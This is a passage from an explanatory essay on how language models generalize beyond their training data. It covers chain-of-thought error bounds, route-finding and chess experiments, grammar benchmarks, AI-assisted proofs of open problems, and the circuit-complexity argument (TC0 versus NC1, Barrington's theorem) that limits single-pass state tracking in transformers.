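A further theorem in the appendix does predict that the chance of a correct response falls exponentially once a problem's novelty passes a threshold. But the proof assumes that every new letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by some factor below one, which is what the experiments were supposed to test. The proof also sets the threshold at a value that can't be above zero, so even mild novelty exceeds it.

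### When practiced steps add up

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, ask a more hopeful question. If a model has learned single steps but has never seen the full task, how large can its error on the full task be? Their answer is

error on the full task ≤ (*Bk* / ln 2) × (sum of the errors on the *T* single steps)

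Here *k* is the number of tokens the model writes at each step. The error is the usual training penalty, which is higher when the model gives the right token a lower probability. *B* is a cap on that penalty.

The proof relies on the fact that if the final answer is wrong, some step was the first to go wrong. Every state before that step was correct, so the mistake happened on the kind of state that the model saw in training, and the model's single-step error already accounts for it. The factor *k* / ln 2 converts the average loss per token into a bound on the probability of a wrong step. When the model's preferred token is wrong, the model has given the right token a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that token is at least ln 2, or (ln 2)/*k* when averaged over the step's *k* tokens. For example, a model that gets 0.5% of single steps wrong will make a mistake somewhere in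 a nine-step task at most 4.5% of the time.

Liang and colleagues also estimate the error from limited training data. The same weights handle every step, so examples from all the steps can be pooled. With *n* examples per step, this error is proportional to √(*T*/*n*), whereas analyzing each step separately would give *T*/√*n*. Unlike the DataAlchemy bound, theirs includes a term for the model's flexibility.

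An upper bound is the right tool here because the aim is to guarantee success. The guarantee requires that each written state contain everything the next step needs, and that the states in the full task resemble those in training. If the states don't resemble those in training, Liang and colleagues add a penalty for every step. The penalty equals the largest gap, over all the models that training could have produced, between the error on training steps and the error on the new task's steps. This gap can be large enough to make the guarantee worthless. The theorem thus explains how a model can solve a new arrangement of familiar steps, but not how it can carry out a new step.

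They test the idea on Atom-Task, which has five operations on strings of Greek letters: reverse the string, exchange letters in fixed pairs, double every letter, remove consecutive repeats, and move the first letter to the end. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-weight model already trained on ordinary text, on training sets of about 5,000 steps in total each. At each step, the model wrote the operation, the string before and after, and the operations still to come. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on tests of different lengths.

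| Training examples | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, written out | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three steps, written out | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three and five steps, written out | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Three steps, answer only | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

Even a model trained only on single steps solved most three-step problems. Including a few short chains in training greatly improved results on longer chains, although the number of steps the model practiced stayed the same. The model apparently has to learn how to link steps as well as how to perform them.

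In the experiment most similar to DataAlchemy's new pairs, one operation appeared in training only by itself, never in a chain. Accuracy on three-step tests was still between 93.6% and 99.5%, depending on the operation. If the five operations are equally common, about half of those tests would lack that operation. Even if every error fell on the tests that included it, accuracy on them would be at least about 87%. On nine-step tests, nearly all of which would include the operation, accuracy ranged from 66.7% to 87.1%.

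Writing out the state also helped. When Liang and colleagues removed the current input and the list of remaining operations from each step, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

Atom-Task has more operations than DataAlchemy, includes examples of single steps, and uses a pretrained model. These differences could explain its better results. Pretraining alone probably doesn't, because Zhao and colleagues saw similar declines when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on their letter problems.

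Liang and colleagues' evidence from ordinary mathematics is weaker. They fine-tuned two models on MetaMathQA problems chosen to differ from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer, then tested them on GSM8K. Qwen 2.5 3B scored between 78.6% and 79.5%, compared with 79.2% after training on a random selection. The shift hardly affected accuracy, but the researchers themselves describe it as a shift within one family of problems. The model had also scored 64.4% before this training, so it already had most of the necessary skills.

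### New maps and longer routes

Some tests examine the effect of a new setting separately from that of a longer task. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, trained an eight-layer transformer to find the shortest route between two points on a grid map with some connections blocked. The model first trained on random walks over all the maps, including those in the test, so it learned which points are neighbors. It then trained on shortest routes from a single map. Given a start and a destination, it had to reply with only a list of moves (north, south, east or west), without writing out any reasoning.

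On maps where it had never seen a shortest route, the model found one more than 90% of the time, as long as the route was no longer than those in training. It had therefore learned something about finding routes that was not tied to particular places. Success on an unknown map would be more impressive, because here the random walks had already shown the model the layout.

With a small training budget, success on new maps was 94% when every training example was a different question, but 82% when there were fewer questions with up to 32 alternative routes for each. Including as many points on the training map as possible also helped. Each point had to appear with a few different destinations, but more than about four added little. These results agree with the theoretical case for variety and are another reason not to generalize from a test with only two operations.

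Success fell to 77.4% on routes of 21 to 30 moves and to 53.0% on those of 31 to 40, all longer than the routes in training. Tong and colleagues thought the model might fail because long routes contain more difficult stretches, or because it could solve each stretch but not join them. To find out, they cut each long route into halves, both within the training length, and gave the model each half as a separate problem.

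| | 21–30 moves | 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the whole route | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Solved both halves separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Solved the whole route, given that it solved both halves | 81.1% | 58.9% |

As routes grew longer, the share whose halves the model could both solve fell by 5 percentage points, while its chance of solving the whole route when it could solve both halves fell by 22 points. Most of the decline therefore came from joining the halves. The random walks in the first stage of training were much longer than any of these routes, so the model had already been trained to write that many moves.

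Liang and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this case, because the model writes out its moves but not its state, which here is its position. It has to work out that position again each time from the starting point and all the moves so far. This may be part of the difficulty, but Tong and colleagues did not test this by adding positions to the text. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares written reasoning with direct answers on small visual maps. Written reasoning greatly improved accuracy when solutions were longer than in training, but accuracy still fell as solutions got longer.

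Tong and colleagues tried several remedies. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct routes, never beat the best model trained on examples. Choosing the shortest of ten attempts raised the scores but did not stop the decline. Adding training routes slightly longer than the test length did help, and success on routes of 30 moves rose to nearly 90% when these made up about 1% of the data. Routes shorter than the test length helped little, even at 12% of the data, and routes of 80 moves made the model worse. As in DataAlchemy, a small amount of the right data was enough to repair a large failure. Developers who know which problems a model will meet can therefore prevent many such failures, but not those involving lengths or combinations that nobody anticipated.

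### Legal moves and good moves in chess

A chess model can follow the rules and still play badly. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million weights on more than 500 million positions, each labeled with the move preferred by Stockfish, a leading chess program. The model takes only the current board as input and outputs a move without searching through possible continuations. The researchers removed from the training data every position that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as a board with three white queens. They then tested the model on those positions and on several stranger ones.

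| Positions | Legal move | Stockfish's first choice | One of Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kind | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Boards with up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

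The model chose legal moves on nearly all the unfamiliar boards, so what it had learned about how the pieces move carried over to new arrangements. In every illegal move it made on the unfamiliar puzzles, it moved a piece that was shielding its own king.

The quality of the model's moves carried over less well. The low score for shuffled starting positions is only weak evidence of poor play, since many opening moves are about equally good and the model can reasonably differ from Stockfish. The drop on game positions with extra pieces is stronger evidence, because these positions mostly come from late in the game, when fewer moves are good and agreement should be easier.

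Full games show a similar pattern. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the model came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last, although it won 107 of its 500 games. Against people and programs on Lichess, its rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in standard chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorized openings and so play worse in Chess960. They could not control who played the model, so this comparison is less reliable than the tournament. An older and much smaller model, described in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), dropped from 2054 in standard blitz chess to 1539 in Chess960 against other programs.

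A later version of the chess study, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, describes the model's rule-following as robust and its strategic reasoning as more limited. Part of the reason may be that checking whether a move is legal requires only the current board, while judging whether it is good depends on what could follow. Stockfish searches possible continuations on every board, but this model has to rely on what it learned from the boards it saw in training.

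### Unfamiliar grammars

General-purpose models can also receive the rules of a new system in the prompt. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) tests models this way with randomly generated grammars. A grammar is a set of rules for building strings. For example, one rule might replace S with A B, another might replace A with C D, and the last rules replace letters with final symbols such as "t43". The model has to decide whether the grammar can produce a given string. There are so many possible grammars that the model has almost certainly never seen the one in the test.

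The researchers generated 200 grammars with up to 500 rules for combining parts, and strings of up to 50 symbols. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on average. OpenAI's o3 scored 70.4%, GPT-4.1 mini 63.4% and o4-mini 59.2%. The other five models scored close to chance. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all eight fell to about chance on the largest grammars.

The main obstacle was therefore the amount of work, not the new rules, since the small grammars were as new as the large ones. In standard methods, the number of operations grows with the size of the grammar and the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long needs about eight times as much work. As strings grew longer, the models wrote more, typically until they were using about a tenth of the tokens available to them, and then wrote less. Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the written reasoning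 of the GPT-4.1 models. By its classification, these models switched from applying the rules to guessing from superficial features at about the same point. OpenAI does not show the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so the change of method in those two models is inferred from the length of their output.

RELIC shows that a model can fail a task even when it has a valid method and enough room to write. Its tests date from April and May 2025, so they don't show whether current models still fail in this way.

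### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem has no published solution that a model could have memorized. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that the proof came from work with the company's model Claude. It was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, according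 to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

These results show that language models can solve problems whose solutions they could not have retrieved. They also rule out the broadest version of Zhao and colleagues' conclusion, that written reasoning breaks down under even a moderate shift from the training data. A long proof of an open problem combines many steps in a way that no training text did. It is less clear whether the proofs contain new ideas or only new combinations of known ones, because a proof checker confirms that each line follows from earlier ones but doesn't show where the approach came from.

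People contributed in different ways. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". People can also dispute where an idea came from. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster believes OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work.

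A proof says very little about how often a model succeeds. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. If each of *N* independent attempts has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* at one in a thousand and *N* at 10,000, this is above 99.99%. Real agents share work and are not independent, so the formula is only an illustration. But it shows how a system can be almost certain to solve a famous problem even if nearly every attempt fails, provided that something reliably identifies the correct one. In mathematics, a proof checker can do that. For someone who asks a model a single question and can't check the answer, the chance of getting a correct one is only *p*.

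Even one attempt can involve a lot of trial and correction. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on complete physics research projects, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting made an average of 194 tool calls per run and took 1.7 hours. Because it had tools and time to revise, its success on such work can't be compared directly with the accuracy of a small transformer that has to answer at once.

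A fixed set of problems shows reliability better, because the failures count too. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Several of its answers were first marked wrong, until the researchers found that the errors were in the human solutions. With 50 problems, a score of 98% is consistent with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. That is high for calculations whose answers the model can't have looked up. But all 50 problems were well defined, so the score doesn't measure how well the model can decide what to calculate, which is also part of research.

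## Why a fixed-depth transformer cannot track every state in one pass

A few well-chosen training examples fixed several of the failures described so far. But no amount of training can remove the single-pass limit on the five-cup puzzle if the conjecture behind that limit is true.

The proof combines two results. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) showed that a circuit of fixed depth can do anything that a transformer does in one pass. In 1989, David Barrington proved that a circuit for the cup puzzle could be used to solve every problem in a large class. Most researchers believe that some problems in that class need deeper circuits.

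### Circuits and their depth

A Boolean circuit is a set of gates that compute with bits (zeros and ones), joined by wires with no loops. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work simultaneously, so depth measures how long the computation takes with unlimited parallel hardware.

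Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length. A method for all lengths is therefore a family of circuits, one for each number of input bits *n*, and theorists classify problems by how the circuits grow with *n*. Two classes matter here:

- NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log *n*.
- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve with threshold gates, which count. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if at least *k* of them are 1 (or, in another version, at most *k*). The size must be polynomial, which means no larger than some fixed power of *n*.

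Parity, the light-switch problem, is in both classes. A circuit with two-input gates can compute the parity of neighboring pairs of bits, then combine the results in pairs until one remains. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 bits, and one more each time the length doubles. A circuit with threshold gates can do it in three levels at any length. For each odd number *k*, the first level checks whether there are at least *k* ones and whether there are at most *k* ones. The second level joins each pair of checks with an AND gate, and the third feeds all the results into one OR gate.

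A circuit of two-input gates can compute a threshold gate in logarithmic depth, so every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. The conjecture TC0 ≠ NC1 is that NC1 also contains problems that are not in TC0.

Merrill and Sabharwal require a single program to generate the circuits for all lengths, using memory proportional to log *n*. Without this requirement, the circuits for different lengths could be unrelated, and someone could build the right answer for each length into its circuit. Such a family can "solve" problems that no computer program can.

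### From a transformer layer to a shallow circuit

The proof assumes log precision, which means that for a text of *n* tokens, each vector in the model must fit into *c* log *n* bits, where *c* is a constant and the logarithm is base 2. With *n* = 1,024 and *c* = 2, that is 20 bits. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers and need a larger *c*, but it can stay constant because the count of numbers doesn't grow with the text. A vector of this size can store a few positions in the text, but not a copy of a long text.

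A circuit can do most of a layer's work with lookup tables because the vectors are short. A function with an input of *c* log *n* bits has only 2^(*c* log *n*) = *n*^*c* possible inputs, so a 20-bit input needs a table of about a million rows. The circuit uses one AND gate to recognize each input. For each output bit, an OR gate combines the AND gates for the inputs that make that bit 1. Including the NOT gates at the start, the circuit has three levels, however complicated the function is.

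A transformer layer has five steps, and the circuit carries out each of them at all positions at once:

1. It computes a score for every pair of positions. A score depends on only two vectors, so a table can provide it, including the dot product and the exponential in the softmax.
2. It adds up the scores at each position to get the total by which the softmax divides.
3. It divides each score by that total and multiplies the result by the vector at the other position. This again has a short input, so another table is enough.
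4. It adds up the *n* weighted vectors.
5. It applies the feedforward network, which works on one position at a time and so needs only a table.

Steps 2 and 4 each add *n* numbers of *c* log *n* bits, which needs threshold gates. A lookup table for the sum would have *n*^(*cn*) rows, which is too many. The circuit shifts the numbers to a common scale, which makes them whole numbers with a polynomial number of digits. It then adds them exactly with a standard fixed-depth threshold circuit and rounds the total back to *c* log *n* bits. Threshold gates suit this addition because the sum of a column of bits is the number of ones in it.

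If *s* is the depth of the addition circuit, the whole transformer needs a circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2*s*) × (number of layers)

The first 3 levels of the circuit turn the tokens and their positions into vectors. The circuit gets wider as the text length *n* grows, but its depth stays the same. A log-precision transformer of fixed depth can therefore solve only problems in TC0.

This argument relies on few details of how transformers work. The tables can represent any rule for scoring pairs of positions and any feedforward network, as long as a program can compute them in a small amount of memory. A different activation function or a better encoding of positions wouldn't remove the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the underlying cause is parallelism. Transformers train efficiently because they process all positions at once, and any equally parallel architecture may have similar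 limits, although the researchers call this idea speculative.

They also prove, in the other direction, that a transformer with 2*d* layers can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth *d* written out in its prompt. Fixed-depth threshold circuits are therefore a reasonable match for what transformers can do, not just a loose upper limit.

### Barrington's theorem

The remaining question is whether the cup puzzle, the word problem for S5, is in TC0. It is in NC1, because a circuit can combine neighboring updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs until one remains, as it does for parity. Each combination is a lookup among 120 × 120 possibilities, so each round has fixed depth, and 1,024 updates take ten rounds.

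Barrington proved that the S5 word problem is also NC1-complete, which means any problem in NC1 can be translated into it. The translation turns each input into a list of rearrangements of the cups. The list leaves every ball where it started if the answer to the original problem is "false", and moves all five balls around in a cycle if the answer is "true".

A single input bit *x* becomes a one-entry list that applies a certain cycle *a* if *x* is 1 and does nothing otherwise. The list for "not *x*" applies the inverse of *a* if *x* is 1, then applies *a* regardless of *x*. The two cancel when *x* is 1, and only *a* remains when *x* is 0.

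The clever part is the AND gate, which uses two cycles:

- *a* moves the ball under cup 1 to cup 2, and continues 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1.
- *b* moves the ball under cup 1 to cup 3, and continues 3 → 5 → 4 → 2 → 1.

For "*x* and *y*", the list has four entries: *a* if *x* is true, *b* if *y* is true, the inverse of *a* if *x* is true, and the inverse of *b* if *y* is true. If *x* is false, only *b* and its inverse can apply, and they cancel. If *y* is false, *a* and its inverse cancel in the same way. If both are true, all four entries apply, and the balls move as follows.

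| Ball starts under | After *a* | After *b* | After inverse of *a* | After inverse of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Cup 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Cup 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cup 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Cup 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The combined effect is 1 → 3 → 2 → 5 → 4 → 1, which is again a single cycle through all five cups, so the result of one AND gate can serve as the input to another. If the next gate needs a different cycle, we can get it by relabeling the cups, and we can merge the relabeling into the first and last entries of the list without making it longer.

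When *x* and *y* are formulas, each of the four entries becomes a list, so an AND gate produces a list at most four times as long as the longer of the two it combines. A NOT gate adds no length, because its extra rearrangement can merge with the last entry. An OR gate has the same limit as an AND gate, because "*x* or *y*" is the same as "not (not *x* and not *y*)". A formula with *d* levels of AND and OR gates therefore becomes a list of at most 4^*d* rearrangements.

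In NC1, *d* is proportional to log *n*, so the length of the list is polynomial in *n*. For 1,024 input bits and a formula of depth 10, the list has at most 4^10 = 1,048,576 entries, or *n*². A formula *k* times as deep gives at most *n*^(2*k*) entries. Any rearrangement of five cups takes at most four swaps, so the argument also works for lists of swaps.

Suppose a transformer of fixed depth could solve the cup puzzle at every length. Then some family of TC0 circuits could solve it too. Those circuits could also solve any other problem in NC1, once its input was translated into a list of rearrangements. The translation adds only a fixed number of levels, because each entry in the list depends on a single input bit. Every problem in NC1 would therefore be in TC0. If the two classes differ, no such transformer exists.

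The construction needs at least five cups. With four, repeating the pattern of *a*, *b* and their inverses eventually yields only the rearrangement that leaves every cup in place, so puzzles with fewer than five cups belong to an easier class.

### Chess moves, variables and coins

The limit extends to any task that contains the cup puzzle. The most elaborate example from Merrill and colleagues uses chess, with five pieces in place of the balls: a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. The rook and the queen on c8 trade places in twelve moves, six by each side. Black plays a8–a7, c8–c6, a7–c7, c6–a6, c7–c8 and a6–a8, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Similar sequences swap other pairs.

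The question is whether the rook is back on a8 at the end. Asking about one piece is enough, because each of Barrington's lists moves either all five objects or none.

A move written as a source and a target square, such as "a7 to c7", doesn't show which piece is moving, so the reader must have kept track of the pieces. Standard chess notation names the type of piece, which may make the task easier. The construction uses legal moves and a position that could arise in a real game, but it ignores the rule that repeated positions can lead to a draw. The chess transformer that Mészáros and colleagues trained didn't need to track the board, because it received the current board as its input.

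A Python program can encode the puzzle more directly. It starts with the list `x = [0, 0, 1, 0, 0]`, and each line swaps two entries, as in `x[1], x[3] = x[3], x[1]`. Finding the 1 after the last swap is the same task as finding a ball. In the story version, five people each hold a coin, all dimes except Carl's, and pairs of them trade. The exact format matters here too. Merrill and colleagues point out that a similar 2023 test by Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster is not NC1-complete in its original format.

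Questions that chain relations together, such as "Who is the mentor of the neighbor of the deputy of Alice?", can also contain a problem of this kind as the chain gets longer. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that answering such questions is NC1-hard if there are five people and each relation rearranges them in a suitable way.

These translations prove that some chess games, programs and stories are too hard for a single pass. They don't show that typical ones are.

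### What the theorem assumes

If TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision can solve the S5 word problem exactly, at every length, in a single pass.

The argument depends on both the single pass and the fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their setup excludes models that read their own earlier output, as in a chain of thought. A transformer whose number of layers grows with log *n* can combine the updates in pairs, as the NC1 circuit does.

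The TC0 limit does not depend on log precision specifically. Earlier work showed that transformers can carry out any computation if their numbers have unlimited precision and their feedforward networks are arbitrarily powerful, but unlimited precision is unrealistic because a single number could store the entire text. Real models typically use 16 or 32 bits per number regardless of the text's length, which is more restrictive than log precision. They can't spread their attention equally over a long enough text, because the weights become too small to represent. David Chiang later proved that transformers remain in TC0 even if the number of bits grows as a polynomial in the length of the text.

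The words "at every length" limit what the theorem can show about any particular model. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their results apply only to sufficiently long inputs, and the theorem doesn't give a length at which a model with, say, 60 layers must start to fail. Every real model also has a maximum text length, and the theorem does not prove that any existing model fails within it.

The theorem rules out exact solutions, so a model that is right on 99% of lists doesn't contradict it. For S5, however, a standard trick closes most of this gap by turning any list of updates into a completely random one. It inserts a random rearrangement followed by its inverse between each pair of neighboring updates, which leaves the combined effect unchanged because the two cancel. It then adds one more random rearrangement at the end, and merges each random rearrangement with the update before it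 and each inverse with the update after it. Undoing the last random rearrangement recovers the original answer.

A model that solves 60% of random lists could be used to solve any particular list almost every time, by disguising the list in many different ways, running the model on each version, and taking the most common answer. Threshold gates can count the answers at a fixed depth, so a fixed-depth transformer can't stay at 60% accuracy on random lists of every length either. This conclusion needs a slightly stronger form of the conjecture, in which the circuits for different lengths may be unrelated. The argument applies only to lists that draw equally on all 120 rearrangements, so it doesn't rule out high accuracy on ordinary documents, where most updates may have nothing to do with the question.

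### The unproved conjecture

Nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ. Merrill and colleagues point out that nobody has even proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) describes the known lower bounds, which show that for some problems a threshold circuit of depth *d* needs at least *n*^(1 + 1/*c*^*d*) wires, where *c* is a constant greater than 1. As the depth increases, the exponent falls towards 1. A single attention layer already compares about *n*² pairs of positions, so these bounds don't rule out any problem for transformers.

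Recent events are a reason for some caution about hardness conjectures. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October. Under this hypothesis, every method of deciding whether a certain type of logical formula can be true takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers had used it since 1999 to argue that many other problems are hard.

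But AI systems have also confirmed a conjecture of this kind. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that the October refutation had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the new proofs raised it to 96%.

Neither result settles whether TC0 and NC1 differ, which appears to be still open in early December 2026. A new lower bound for checking whether a list contains any repeated item doesn't settle it either. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) connects that bound, from an OpenAI preprint, to circuits of two-input gates, whose size must grow faster than the length of the list. But a fixed-depth circuit can check for repeats by comparing every pair of items at once, so no lower bound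 for this problem could separate the two classes.

If the conjecture is false, a fixed-depth circuit can solve the cup puzzle. Transformers still might not be able to, because they may be able to express only some of the problems in TC0. Other limits could also remain. The general form of the RELIC task is to decide whether an arbitrary grammar produces a given string. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can't do this in one pass when the grammar's rules may delete symbols. Their result assumes only that some problem solvable in polynomial time is outside TC0, which is weaker than the conjecture.

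They also suggest testing such conjectures with transformers. If a trained model perfectly solved ever longer lists of swaps in a single pass, that would be evidence that the S5 word problem is in TC0 after all.

### Limits that need no conjecture

Michael Hahn proved the first limits of this kind in 2020, without relying on any conjecture. He showed that transformers with hard attention, in which each attention operation draws on only the highest-scoring position, can't compute parity or check whether brackets are balanced in texts of arbitrary length. Chen and colleagues note that two layers of ordinary softmax attention are enough for both tasks. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem covers realistic attention, but using it to prove that transformers can't do a particular task requires a conjecture.

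Strong lower bounds on the size of transformers are hard to prove when every position can attend to every other, because a strong enough bound would also resolve long-standing questions about circuits. Chen and colleagues got around this obstacle by using the fact that each position in a language model can draw only on earlier positions.

Their task is a chain of lookups in which the tables come in an inconvenient order. Suppose a prompt lists the phone number of each office, then the office of each employee, and finally the name of one employee whose phone number the model must give. The phone list comes first, so its positions contain no information about that employee. The model has to find the office in one layer and the phone number in a later one. The full task has *L* lookups, most of which also depend on an extra piece of information at the end of the prompt.

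Chen and colleagues prove that a transformer with *L* layers can't solve this task if

*H* × *d* × *p* ≤ *n*^(1/2^(4*L*))

Here *H* is the number of attention heads (parallel attention operations) in each layer, *d* is the number of values each head handles per position, and *p* is the number of bits per value. With one more layer, a very small transformer is enough.

The proof treats the transformer's computation as a game between players who each hold one part of the prompt. In each round, which corresponds to one layer, players with later parts receive short messages from players with earlier parts. Chen and colleagues show that after every round, many different versions of the earlier tables would have produced the same messages. After *L* rounds, the last player must give the same answer for all of these versions, although some have different correct answers.

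In practice, this limit is extremely weak. Olmo 3 7B, an open model that *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses for comparison, has 32 heads per layer. With 128 values per head and 16 bits per value, *H* × *d* × *p* is 65,536. For a transformer with two such layers, the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 2^4096 tokens, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The theorem is important because it proves, without relying on an unproven conjecture, that an extra layer can make a task much easier, but it can't explain a failure in any real model.

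The bound also doesn't apply to the cup puzzle, because the lookup task has a fixed number of steps and tables that grow with the prompt, whereas the cup puzzle has tiny updates and a growing number of steps. According to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, it was still open in 2025 whether a similar bound holds even for plain chains of lookups, without the extra information at the end or restrictions on attention. For the five cups, the limit on fixed-depth transformers still depends on the assumption that TC0 ≠ NC1.

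## Which kinds of state are hard, and how much depth they need

The cup puzzle is an extreme case, and much of the state in ordinary text is simpler. For example, a reader needs only the most recent change of address to know where someone lives now. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, the 2026 paper that introduces the StateBench test, sorts tasks with a finite number of states into four levels and compares kinds of transformer by the level each can handle in a single pass.

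### Four levels of state

The levels correspond to the four kinds of program statement described earlier.

| Level | Line of code | What the model has to track | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once (r-trivial) | `let x = 4` | A value that stays fixed once set | Whether an alarm has gone off yet |
| Overwrite (aperiodic) | `x = 2` | The latest value | Someone's current address |
| Solvable | `x = x + 3` | A value that depends on its own old value | A light switch or a clock |
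| General | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | Which variable holds which value | The five cups |

Each level includes all the simpler ones. The names in brackets are algebraic terms with exact definitions. A write-once system never returns to a state after leaving it, like a checklist whose boxes can't be unticked.

A system is aperiodic if repeating any update or series of updates *u* eventually stops making a difference. In symbols, for every *u* there is a number *k* such that *u*^*k* = *u*^(*k*+1), where *u*^*k* means doing *u* *k* times. Setting x to 2 meets this condition with *k* = 1, because a second assignment changes nothing. Flipping a light switch doesn't meet it for any *k*, because every flip changes the state.

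Solvable systems can cycle like this, but only if all their cycles are built from simple counters. Systems at the general level can have cycles of any kind.

The form of the code only roughly indicates the level. Swapping the values of two variables is the same task as flipping a switch, and swaps among up to four variables belong to the solvable level. The StateBench paper uses problems with 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables and classes every problem with swaps as general, although by the algebraic definition those with two or four variables are only at the solvable level.

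Simpler statements can also combine to produce an exchange. Three copies through a spare variable (`tmp = x`, `x = y`, `y = tmp`) swap x and y, and StateBench uses this form for its swaps.

### Building any system from a few parts

In 1965, Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that a chain of basic parts can reproduce any update system with a finite number of states. The parts are of two types:

- A memory cell, or flip-flop, keeps the last value written to it.
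- A simple group is a reversible system that doesn't break down into smaller ones. The most basic examples are counters that return to zero after a prime number of steps, such as a light switch, which does so after two.

Each part of the chain receives only the current update and the states of the parts before it. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) compares this decomposition to factoring a whole number into primes.

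One of their examples works like a bus on a circular route with five stops, numbered 0 to 4. The command "advance" moves the bus one stop in its current direction, and "reverse" turns it around. The order of the commands matters. From stop 0, "advance, reverse" leaves the bus at stop 1, but "reverse, advance" leaves it at stop 4. Two counters are still enough, one of length two for the direction and one of length five for the stop.

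| Command | Direction | Change | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | forward | | 0 |
| Advance | forward | +1 | 1 |
| Advance | forward | +1 | 2 |
| Reverse | backward | 0 | 2 |
| Advance | backward | −1 | 1 |
| Reverse | forward | 0 | 1 |
| Advance | forward | +1 | 2 |
| Advance | forward | +1 | 3 |

A transformer can fill in this table one column at a time instead of one row at a time. One block of layers finds the direction at every position at once by checking whether the number of reversals so far is odd. The next block adds up the changes and takes the remainder after division by five. The number of blocks depends on how many parts the system has, so a list of a thousand commands needs no more blocks than a short one.

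The four levels need different parts. Write-once systems need only a memory cell that nothing can reset. Aperiodic systems need ordinary memory cells, and solvable systems may also need counters.

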